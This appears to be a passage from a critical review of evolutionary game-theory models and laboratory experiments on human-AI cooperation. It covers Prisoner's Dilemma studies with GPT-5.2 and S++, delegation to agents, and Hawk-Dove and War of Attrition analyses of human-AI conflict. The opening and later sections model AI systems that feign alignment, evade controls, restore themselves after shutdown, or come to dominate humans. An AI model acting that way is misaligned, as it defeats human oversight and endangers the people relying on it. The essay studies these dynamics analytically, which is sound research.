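The insurance is worth less if self-directed copies also recover. In this example, the best share of aligned copies is zero once people mistakenly restore more than about 43% of self-directed copies. AI that can restore itself weakens the incentive in a similar way. Growth in the number of AI systems can also weaken it, because people have limited capacity and can restore a smaller share of them.

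Selection also acts on people's behaviour in the model. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, so people who don't check do better. If those who check also get some private benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Checking and alignment can then decline together, because less checking leads to less alignment, which makes checking less worthwhile.

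The model's conditions for human survival can be stricter than its conditions for selection to favour any alignment, so some alignment may not be enough for people to survive. If AI can't restore itself, it becomes more exposed to failures as the human population shrinks, so under the model's assumptions it can't drive humans to extinction. Humans lose this protection if AI can restore itself.

Restricting AI that looks self-directed isn't a simple fix either. When people sometimes misjudge which AI is self-directed, weak penalties don't deter self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones leave AI better off pretending to be aligned or evading the controls than complying. Where penalties produce real alignment, it declines after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

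## Experiments in which people play against or alongside AI

Most models of mixed populations assume that people care only about payoffs, treat AI partners like human ones and copy whoever earns more. Experiments with people can test each of these assumptions, but few have used recent language models.

### Cooperating with a person or a machine

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paid 234 people at two British universities to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17. When only one player defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. Participants played seven games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In each game they faced a new person or a reset copy of the model, and they knew whether they were playing a person or the model.

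| Partner | Chat | Participants | Participants' cooperation rate | Rate in the last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 54 | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 72 | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | before every round | 54 | 76% | 80% |

One conversation before each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points without changing any payoff. In repeated-game theory, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria at a continuation probability of 0.8, so talking can raise cooperation by helping players settle on the better one. The mixed-population models don't include communication, so they leave out the largest effect in this experiment.

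When they could talk, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with each other. The difference of 8 points is of borderline statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. It could also come from the set-up, since the participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and had 120 seconds before each round, while those who chatted with a person were in Birmingham and had 40.

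No participant played a human partner without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people cooperate less with a machine than with a person when there is no chat. Anwar and Georgalos cite three 2025 studies in which cooperation fell when participants knew they were playing an AI, so people may well cooperate less with a machine in this case too.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues paired 698 people online with either another person or a learning algorithm called S++ for at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was human and told the rest the opposite, so that they could separate the effect of what the partner was from the effect of what people believed it was.

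People cooperated 46% of the time with the algorithm and 41% with other people. But telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the algorithm's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but from the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had just done. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people are better off treating the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

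The label also affected the algorithm indirectly. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and moves towards the payoffs S++ has recently earned. When people knew they were playing a bot, they defected more, so the target fell further, and a lower target makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A model in which the AI follows a fixed rule can't represent this, so it may understate how much people's prejudice lowers their own payoffs.

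### Exploiting cooperative AI

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine one-shot experiments with nearly 2,000 people. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

In one study's Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player nothing. 75% of second players chose the equal split when the first player was human, and 34% did when it was an AI. Yet they had expected humans to cooperate 79% of the time and AI 83%. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

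The gap between cooperation with humans and with AI nearly disappeared in a Stag Hunt, where 86% of participants cooperated with humans and 80% with AI. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns less than by cooperating, but still more than the partner. If people wanted to outscore AI, they should have cooperated less with it in this game too, so Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit AI for personal gain. In another game, participants who took advantage of an AI's kind act felt less guilty than those who did the same to a person.

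Players who cared only about payoffs would never choose the equal split in the Trust game, whether their partner was a human or an AI. People sometimes choose it with both, but less often with AI, so their behaviour towards AI is closer to what the models assume. This supports the concern, based on the models, that Samaritan AI gives people no payoff reason to cooperate.

One objection is that exploiting these AI agents hurt nobody. The points were worth 2 cents each, so a second player gained 60 cents by taking everything, and a machine has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this by telling some participants in later experiments that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution may seem too remote for people to feel much sympathy for it, and they might behave differently if the AI were playing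 for a particular person.

The gap is also not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants.

| Cooperation rate | with a human | with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
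| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The paper describes the exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. The 10-point gap in the Japanese Trust game could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real gap. The data better support the conclusion that the gap is smaller in Japan. Both datasets predate ChatGPT, and people in either country may feel differently about AI now.

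### Algorithms that keep people cooperating

An AI that meets the same person repeatedly can retaliate, so exploiting it is less attractive. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could cooperate with people in many kinds of repeated game. They first compared 25 algorithms with one another, and S++ was the most successful under the replicator dynamics at all three game lengths they tried. But when S++ played people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The success of S++ in a simulated population of algorithms was therefore a poor guide to how well it would cooperate with people, although people also struggled to cooperate with each other.

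S++ chooses from a set of strategies. Some of them offer a way of sharing the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it. S++ rules out strategies that cannot reach its target payoff, follows one of the others for several rounds, and then updates the target. Crandall and colleagues added messages to S++ to create S#. Before each round, S# can use phrases from a fixed list to describe the strategy it is following. It also favours strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

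In the final experiment, 66 people played three games against S# or one another. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. People were less reliable partners than S#. Many stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises, while S# usually did what it had proposed. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human, so the experiment avoided any loss of cooperation from disclosing that S# was a machine. The later results with GPT-5.2 are stronger evidence that talking helps, because those participants knew they were talking to an AI.

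People also usually ended cooperation with GPT-5.2. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of them. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants in this condition always defected, apart from occasional errors. They compare this to the exploitation of benevolent machines in one-shot games, but here constant defection earned less than cooperation because GPT-5.2 played something close to Tit for Tat. Against Tit for Tat, steady cooperation earns 150 points in an average game of five rounds, while constant defection earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Points in the one game that counted for payment were worth 8 pence each, so constant defection would have cost a participant about £3.60. A more likely explanation is that people misjudged how the AI would respond.

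When participants chatted before every round, the pattern was different. An estimated 40% of those who played the AI cooperated unconditionally and none played Tit for Tat, compared with 15% and 40% of those who played a human. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with AI. If so, a less benevolent AI could take advantage of them. But the two strategies differ only after somebody has defected, and just 16% of the rounds with the AI came after a defection, so the estimates are based on little relevant data.

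They also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people with messages from GPT-5.2. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in the condition with chat before every round, where the human participants made only about 14 threats. Most of the empty threats must therefore have been GPT-5.2's, so the finding about threats seems to describe the AI more than the people.

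Older language models were less cooperative partners. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a simulated player that defected once and then always cooperated. Without chat, GPT-5.2 often kept punishing until the end of the game, which can also look unforgiving, but many of its partners kept defecting, and Tit for Tat would have kept punishing them too.

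Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play two ten-round games against GPT-4. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses these scores. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the option that gave it more points. For some participants, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the turn-taking game, this made coordination more common and raised people's scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation and left people's scores about the same.

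A small change to an AI's prompt can therefore change how well people do when they play with it. The experiment can't show whether people treat AI differently from humans, because all the participants played with GPT-4, although the instructions said the partner might be a person. The stakes were also tiny, as defecting against a cooperator gained 2 points, worth about 2 pence.

### Delegating the decision

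People may also let an agent play for them. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied this at a risk of 90% in the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models.

| Players in each group | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
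| Six agents chosen from a list of five | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents configured by participants | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

The agents were simple programs. One never contributed, two contributed a fixed amount, and two adjusted their contributions to what the rest of the group had given. Participants who configured their own agent could set its first contribution and how it responded to the others.

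Groups of agents succeeded more often (20 of 23) than groups of people (8 of 12). With so few groups, though, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if delegation made no difference. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that also supports the idea that people can program agents to solve this dilemma.

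If the improvement is real, it may come from planning ahead. People who play each round themselves can lose patience with the others and stop contributing, which they can't do once they have handed their decisions to an agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier research on other games, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent and also when they only wrote down a plan for every situation. Asking people to commit to a plan might therefore work as well as giving them an AI.

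Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared participants' choices of agent with the mix that an evolutionary model predicted. Participants chose the most generous agent and the reciprocal one more often than predicted, and less often chose the agent that never contributed. But each person chose only once, before seeing any results, whereas evolutionary models describe what happens after people have compared results and changed their choices. The experiment therefore shows where such a process might start, but provides little evidence about its outcome.

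Most participants also said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though groups of agents succeeded more often than groups of people. Participants had no direct comparison between the two, so they may not have known this. Still, if people are willing to give up some payoff to stay in control, a model in which users adopt an agent whenever it earns more would leave out that preference.

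Mixed groups did about as well as all-human groups, even though their agents came from groups that had succeeded. People may have contributed less because the agents contributed more, as Terrucha and colleagues' model of the same dilemma predicts. The evidence is ambiguous, because people in successful mixed groups more often contributed the maximum than people in successful all-human groups, but they also more often contributed nothing. In the failed mixed groups, 12 of the 15 human players believed that the humans had given more, but the agents had given very slightly more.

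### Learning from AI partners

In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the effect of the bot label showed no significant change over 50 rounds, even though participants who cooperated more with the algorithm tended to earn more. In an imitation model, by contrast, a mistaken prejudice against AI should fade as people see that cooperating with it earns more.

The results with GPT-5.2 are more encouraging. In the condition without chat, the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. Some of this rise may come from the later games being shorter, which gave cooperation less time to break down. The rest suggests that people learned how the AI would play. Starting a new game may have helped, because they could try cooperating again with a partner that had no record of their earlier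 defections.

Even so, this is learning from one's own results, as a reinforcement learner does, not imitation. Someone who always defects never finds out what cooperation would have earned. In an imitation model, that person would see a cooperator doing better and might switch. Participants in these repeated games could work out their partner's points, but they couldn't compare strategies across a whole population.

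People who do copy may not copy what works best. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, participants passed solutions to a task from one to the next, and an algorithm introduced a solution that worked very well but went against human biases. People quickly lost the solution unless they were repeatedly exposed to it. Fermi imitation depends only on payoffs, so it leaves out such biases. The finding does fit one feature of the mixed-population models, in which AI agents never change their behaviour and so provide constant examples to copy. The task was not a social dilemma, though, so the experiment can't show whether people would copy an AI's cooperation.

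People may also carry behaviour learned with AI into their interactions with other people. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Harrell and Traeger that found this effect when people played games with bots and later with humans. Most of the mixed-population models assume it, because each person in them uses the same strategy with everyone.

An experiment could test imitation directly by showing participants the moves and earnings of a few other players between games, some human and some AI, and letting them change strategy. Researchers could then estimate selection strength from how often participants copied another player at each difference in earnings. In Booker and colleagues' model, selection strength determines whether Samaritan or Discriminatory AI promotes cooperation more. Comparing how often participants copied humans and AI with equal earnings would show whether they learn from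 both in the same way.

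## The proposal to model human-AI relations with three classic games

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, propose treating the whole relationship between humans and AI as an evolutionary game and using the theory to predict how that relationship will develop. This is much broader than the experiments above, which put people and AI into games whose payoffs the researchers had chosen. They list thirteen evolutionary models and examine three: Hawk-Dove, the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the War of Attrition. In the War of Attrition, two rivals compete to outlast each other. A revised version of the paper adds a simulation called SOHAI-Chess.

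The proposal uses Hawk-Dove to predict a balance of restraint and aggression in which neither dominates. It uses the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to predict that humans and AI will adapt to each other, and that this could lead to cooperation, escalation or convergence, depending on memory and rewards. Evidence could hardly contradict this second prediction because it covers so many outcomes. For the War of Attrition, the proposal predicts conventions for sharing resources, optimal lengths for contests, or one-sided outcomes, depending on how much each side values the resource and how much loss it can tolerate.

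Doreswamy and Horstmanshof acknowledge that they examined only three models, for lack of time and resources, and that they assume AI capabilities will grow predictably, without a major shift in the technology. They also say that they give little attention to culture and ethics and that the subject needs empirical studies. The Hawk-Dove prediction has a more basic problem, which appears when the game is written for two populations.

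### Hawk-Dove with two populations

The usual balance of Hawks and Doves arises in a single population, where a Hawk can meet another Hawk from the same population, but a contest between a human and an AI always has one player from each side. Let *x* be the share of humans who play Hawk and *y* the share of AI agents that do. The prize is worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury of *C*.

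Against an AI Hawk, a human Hawk gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average and a human Dove gets 0. Against an AI Dove, a human Hawk gets *V* and a human Dove gets *V*/2. The human Hawk's advantage over the human Dove is therefore

*y*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *y*)*V*/2 = (*V* − *Cy*)/2.

Only the AI's behaviour appears in this expression, because humans in this model fight only AI. The same reasoning applies to the AI side, so the replicator equations are

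ẋ = *x*(1 − *x*)(*V* − *Cy*)/2

ẏ = *y*(1 − *y*)(*V* − *Cx*)/2,

where the dot means the rate of change over time.

If *V* is greater than *C*, both brackets are always positive and both sides end up all Hawk. If *C* is greater than *V*, there is a resting point at *x* = *y* = *V*/*C*, the same mix as in a single population. To see whether it is stable, let *u* and *v* be small deviations of *x* and *y* from that point. The equations then reduce to

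u̇ = −*kv* and v̇ = −*ku*, with *k* = *V*(*C* − *V*)/(2*C*).

Adding the two equations shows that *u* + *v* shrinks at rate *k*, and subtracting them shows that *u* − *v* grows at rate *k*. If both sides become slightly more aggressive by the same amount, they return to the mix, but any difference between them grows. The mix is therefore called a saddle point, because a ball on a saddle rolls back to the middle along one line and falls off along another.

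The difference also keeps growing far from the resting point. The equations imply that the gap between ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) changes at the rate *C*(*x* − *y*)/2, so the side that starts with more Hawks always increases its lead. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 4, suppose 52% of humans and 48% of AI agents start as Hawks. The shares reach about 90% and 10% after 7 units of time, and 99% and 1% after just under 10. The side that starts with more Hawks ends as Hawk and the other ends as Dove, even if the initial difference is small.

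*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played Hawk-Dove continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When everyone belonged to one population, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. Dividing the same players into two populations, with the same payoffs, moved play clearly towards one population choosing Hawk and the other Dove. The experiment confirms the predicted effect of the division, but all the players were human, so it leaves open whether AI would play the same way.

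The result holds beyond Hawk-Dove. If the two players in a contest always have different roles and both know which is which, a mixed strategy cannot be evolutionarily stable. The standard source is Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, a 1978 working paper published as a journal article in 1980. The lecture notes of Geritz (2011) give a short proof. At a mixed equilibrium, a human who always plays Hawk earns the same as other humans. In a single population, extra Hawks would then earn less because they would meet one another more often. But humans who fight only AI never meet another human Hawk, so selection does not remove the extra Hawks.

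### Contests within each side

Humans also compete with humans, and AI agents with AI agents. If each player uses one strategy for every opponent, these contests can restore the balance. Suppose a share *w* of each player's contests are with its own kind. The human Hawk's advantage becomes

(*V* − *C*[*wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*])/2,

and near the mixed point the difference between the two sides now grows at rate *k*(1 − 2*w*). This is negative when *w* is above one half. Humans and AI can therefore both settle at a mix of Hawks and Doves, as long as each side fights mostly among itself.

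In *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann analysed a family of models that runs from one population to two in this way. Besides the shared mix and the complete split, they found a third kind of outcome, in which one population mixes while the other plays a single strategy. Benndorf and colleagues (2021) describe this as a hybrid. For example, if the prize is worth a quarter of the injury and 40% of each side's contests are between its own members, one side can end up all Dove while 62.5% of the other side plays Hawk. Their laboratory experiments, again with people only, largely matched the theory, though the later one, with 48 variants of the game, showed some systematic deviations.

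The condition on *w* no longer matters if players can tell human opponents from AI opponents. People could then be Doves with one another and Hawks with AI, or the reverse, and their strategy towards AI would evolve independently of the contests among humans. The experiments with labelled bots suggest that people make this distinction, at least in some countries.

Randomness can also produce a balance. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, found that noisy behaviour makes the split between two populations less extreme. Suppose *V* = 2, *C* = 4, and both sides choose by the Boltzmann formula from Q-learning. At a temperature of 1/3, one side plays Hawk 93% of the time and the other 7%. At 1/2 or above, the split disappears and both sides play Hawk half the time. The balance Doreswamy and Horstmanshof describe is therefore possible,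 but here it arises because players respond weakly to payoffs, whereas they attribute it to the cost of conflict.

### Ownership and permanent losers

Whether a player acts as a Hawk or a Dove can depend on who owns the contested resource, rather than on who is human and who is AI. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed animals that know whether they own a territory or are intruding on it. A player following the strategy they called Bourgeois plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If everyone follows it, nobody fights, and players who are owners half the time average a payoff of *V*/2.

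| Pattern, with *V* = 2 and *C* = 4 | Average payoff to humans | Average payoff to AI | Stable in two populations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays Dove | 1 | 1 | no |
| Half of each side plays Hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Humans play Hawk, AI plays Dove | 2 | 0 | yes |
| AI plays Hawk, humans play Dove | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Owner plays Hawk, intruder plays Dove | 1 | 1 | yes |

Ownership is only one possible signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles don't affect the payoffs, the stable outcomes in Selten's model correspond to strict, symmetric plans in which each player's action depends on an outside signal. One such plan is the rule that whoever was using the resource first keeps it. This result is probably the best theoretical support for Doreswamy and Horstmanshof's idea of conventions between humans and AI, although they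 derive the idea from a different game. A convention can let one side win every time, so the theory doesn't imply that conventions between humans and AI would be fair.

A convention that makes the same individuals lose every time may also break down. Grafen (1987) points out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that *V* and *C* depend on how everyone else behaves. Suppose animals can breed only on a territory, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. An intruder that always retreats will almost never breed, so it risks little by fighting, even if losing means death. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. In the example above, if an animal that always yields can expect a future worth only 1, then *C* is at most 1 for that animal, not 4. Fighting an owner then gives it (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average, and retreating gives it 0.

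The difference between humans and AIs is the kind Grafen had in mind, because neither can become the other. Age is different, since the young who yield today will be old later. Whether the desperado effect would apply depends on what the loser gives up. An AI that always yields to people may be copied more because it yields, in which case yielding is no handicap. But people who permanently lost access to something they needed to live would have strong reason to fight for it, and the equations with a fixed *V* and *C* would then wrongly predict peace.

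### The War of Attrition

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, introduced a model of contests without physical contact, in which the animal that carries on longer wins. Each player loses *c* per unit of time until one withdraws, and the other gets a prize worth *V*. The players can't share the prize.

No fixed waiting time is stable. If everyone waited exactly ten weeks, someone prepared to wait a little longer would win every time. The stable strategy in a single population with equal stakes is to wait for a random time. To find it, consider a player deciding whether to hold on for one more short moment. Holding on costs *c* times the length of the moment. It wins *V* if the opponent gives up in that moment. The two balance when the opponent gives up at a constant rate of *c*/*V*, so the probability that a player is still prepared to wait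 at time *t* is

e^(−*ct*/*V*).

This is the exponential distribution, with an average of *V*/*c*. If the prize is worth 10 and waiting costs 1 a week, players are prepared to wait ten weeks on average, but about 10% would give up in the first week and 14% would wait more than twenty. The contest ends when the first player withdraws, which takes five weeks on average, so the average cost is 5 for each player and 10 for both. As Grafen notes, the costs equal the value of winning, so the model predicts far more conflict than would be good for the population.

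The result changes when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to humans and 10 to an AI, and waiting costs each of them 1 a week. A mixed equilibrium still exists, but each side has to give up at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving up. Humans therefore give up at a rate of 1/10 a week and the AI at a rate of 1/20, so humans would win only a third of the contests, although they value the prize twice as much. This equilibrium isn't stable between two populations either, for the same reason as in Hawk-Dove.

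In the stable outcome, one side withdraws at once because it expects the other to hold on. If the AI expects humans to wait more than ten weeks, it would lose more by staying in than the prize is worth. In theory, the reverse is also possible, and humans should give up immediately if they expect the AI to wait more than twenty weeks. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that either convention is stable only if the winner's "reserve strategy", what it would do in a fight, is damaging enough. In a population that follows the convention, nobody normally sees the reserve strategy.

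Occasional mistakes make one convention more stable than the other. Humans can deter the AI by being ready to spend a little over 10 on a prize worth 20 to them, but the AI can deter humans only by being ready to spend over 20 on a prize worth 10 to it. If a human mistakenly fails to yield, carrying out the AI's threat uses up more than the prize is worth, so selection should weaken that threat. The side with the higher ratio of *V* to *c* is therefore more likely to stay while the other yields.

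That conclusion assumes that each side knows what the prize is worth to the other. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) considered players who know only their own valuation, and described an example with a family of asymmetric equilibria. These equilibria differ in how much more stubborn one side is than the other, so the theory doesn't determine how stubborn each side will be.

Of Doreswamy and Horstmanshof's three predictions, one-sided outcomes follow most directly from this model. Conventions about who withdraws also follow, but sharing doesn't, because the winner takes the whole prize. The sides could share the total by taking turns winning different resources, but this would require a signal such as ownership. The symmetric contest has no optimal length, and a one-sided contest ends immediately.

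### What would count as a prize, a cost and withdrawal

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof give an example of conflict in which an AI that pursues its objectives without constraint is a Hawk, and people respond as Hawks by regulating or disconnecting it. This response doesn't fit the Hawk-Dove game. When *C* is greater than *V*, the best reply to a Hawk is to play Dove, because the payoff from fighting, (*V* − *C*)/2, is negative. Meeting aggression with aggression is reciprocity, which belongs to the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also expect mutual Dove play to allow cooperation to develop, but a Hawk does best in a population of Doves.

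The example makes more sense if fights aren't even. Hawk-Dove gives each Hawk a 50% chance of winning, whereas people can switch off most AI systems and no AI system can switch off people. Let *p* be the chance that humans win a fight. A human Hawk who meets an AI Hawk then gets

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when *p* is above *C*/(*V* + *C*), or two thirds with *V* = 2 and *C* = 4. Above that value, playing Hawk is best for humans whatever the AI does, and the AI does best to yield. Below one third, the roles are reversed. Only between one third and two thirds does the starting mix decide the outcome. The prediction depends less on the cost of conflict than on whether disconnection would work.

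The outcome also depends on how much people lose by disconnecting the AI. At *p* = 0.9, a human Hawk gets 1.4 in a fight. If people rely on the system so heavily that losing it reduces this payoff by 1.5, they are better off giving way. In this model, an AI could come to dominate because people need it, even if it never becomes harder to switch off.

The War of Attrition may better fit a dispute over regulation. Suppose a regulator blocks a model until its developer changes it. The prize is getting one's way about the change. While the block lasts, the developer loses revenue and the public loses whatever benefit the model would bring, which the regulator counts as its own loss. The developer withdraws by making the change, and the regulator by lifting the block. If the change would cost the developer 20 and it loses 5 a week during the block, it should hold out for at most four weeks. If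 the regulator values the change at 30 and the public loses 2 a week, the regulator can hold out for fifteen weeks. Since the regulator can outlast the developer, the developer should make the change at once.

The AI isn't a player in this version, because the developer receives the revenue and makes the decision. To be a player, the AI would need a prize *V* and a waiting cost *c* of its own. An idle program uses almost no energy and doesn't age, so its waiting cost might be close to zero. Its ratio of *V* to *c* would then be enormous, and the model would predict that people always give in. That prediction depends on the assumption that the program values the prize at all. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof don't define any of these quantities for a particular dispute, and without them the games can't be used to predict which side would yield.

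### The SOHAI-Chess simulation

SOHAI-Chess (Simulation of Human-AI Interaction in Complex Health Services) is a web application in which a simulated human plays many rounds of each of the three games against a simulated ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. "Health services" here refers to health policy and regulation, not the treatment of patients. The application represents the human and each language model with sets of adjustable numerical traits, so the models themselves don't play.

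Most of the human traits come from a review of eight papers on decision-making in health services. A trait's default value is the share of those papers that mention it.

| Human trait | Papers that mention it | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Expertise | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Morality | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive bias | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |
| Compassion | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Adaptation | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |

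Doreswamy and Horstmanshof interpret these values as the relative importance of each trait. But how often researchers mention a trait is a poor measure of how strongly it affects what people do. Compassion may matter a great deal in two papers and be outside the topic of the other six. With only eight papers, one more mention raises a trait's value by 0.125, which would double the value for adaptation. Adaptation, the trait that matters most for a theory of mutual change, was one of 32 traits that only one paper mentioned. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof included it because the brain can change in response to experience.

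The AI has six traits: cooperation, memory depth, learning, cost tolerance, autonomy and capability. Published studies supply the defaults for cooperation, memory depth and cost tolerance, and benchmark scores supply capability. The defaults for learning and autonomy are assumptions, based on what the companies have written about their design principles and training. (The references for these seem to be the wrong way round, with Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI cited for ChatGPT and OpenAI's paper on following instructions cited for Claude.)

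In the simulation, Claude tends towards cooperation in Hawk-Dove, reciprocity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and a convention for sharing resources in the War of Attrition. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof gave Claude a relatively high setting for cooperation and a moderate one for autonomy to reflect its design as a collaborative tool. They note that the results are consistent with the present use of language models to support decisions. This is weak confirmation, because they had already built a similar role into the settings.

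The treatment of capability has a similar problem. The simulation assumes that the cost of escalation, *C*, rises with an AI's capability, and in its results a more capable Claude leads to more restraint. In a single population, the share of Hawks is *V*/*C*, so the assumption alone produces this pattern. If *V* is 2 and capability raises *C* from 4 to 8, the share falls from 50% to 25%.

The result reverses if a more capable AI raises the cost of losing only for humans, from 4 to 8, while its own cost stays at 4. In the two-population equations with *V* = 2 and 40% Hawks on each side at the start, a human Hawk initially earns 0.6 less than a human Dove, while an AI Hawk earns 0.2 more than an AI Dove. Human Hawks die out and AI Hawks take over, so only the humans show restraint. A more capable AI might also be more likely to win a fight, which would further favor this outcome.

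In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the human agent has six possible strategies: Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and random play. Four of them cooperate in every round with a partner that always cooperates. If the human agent used all six equally often against such a partner, it would cooperate 75% of the time. A high setting for AI cooperation and a list of mostly reciprocal strategies therefore account for much of any cooperative result.

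The setting for Claude is also hard to justify as a fixed trait, because results differ between Claude models. In Han and colleagues' payoff-scaling study, which Doreswamy and Horstmanshof cite for cost tolerance, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than the Gemini model at every scale. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's tests.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say that outcomes emerge from the rounds of play and aren't fixed in advance. That can be true of a single run even if the settings determine the general tendency. Users can move the sliders, so they could check how often cooperation survives when the traits take random values or when greater capability reduces what the AI loses by escalating. Comparing the simulation with a record of real interactions would be even more informative. The simulation is also limited as an *evolutionary* model, because its human adapts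 along a preset learning curve and neither player belongs to a population in which successful strategies spread.

### The DeepMind experiments

*Serious Games* also cites two experiments by the AI company DeepMind as evidence that AI already behaves as these games describe, but neither experiment used the game it is cited for.

The first claim is that DeepMind applied the War of Attrition to AI agents competing for limited computing resources, and that the agents learned when to withdraw by weighing costs and predicting their opponents. The cited paper, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), is about training methods for games in which no single strategy beats all the others, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Its two test games are Colonel Blotto and a game in which players position servers to attract customers. In Colonel Blotto, two players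 simultaneously divide ten coins each among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game.

Neither game involves waiting or withdrawing. Balduzzi and colleagues mention computing resources only because they gave each training method the same computational budget to make the comparison fair. The games are also zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a War of Attrition, both players lose by carrying on, which is the reason to withdraw.

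The second claim is closer to its source. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof write that DeepMind applied the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to two AI players, which cooperated or competed depending on the context, and that this shows AI players making strategic decisions. The source is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the study of Gathering and Wolfpack. Agents in Gathering did learn to attack more when apples were scarce and when a player who had been hit stayed out of the game for longer. But separate agents learned in each environment, and no agent assessed its situation and switched between cooperating and competing.

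Leibo and colleagues also designed the agents to treat each other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other was learning. They say their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, whereas in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, caring more about the future usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of attacking a rival comes only later, when there are more apples left to collect.

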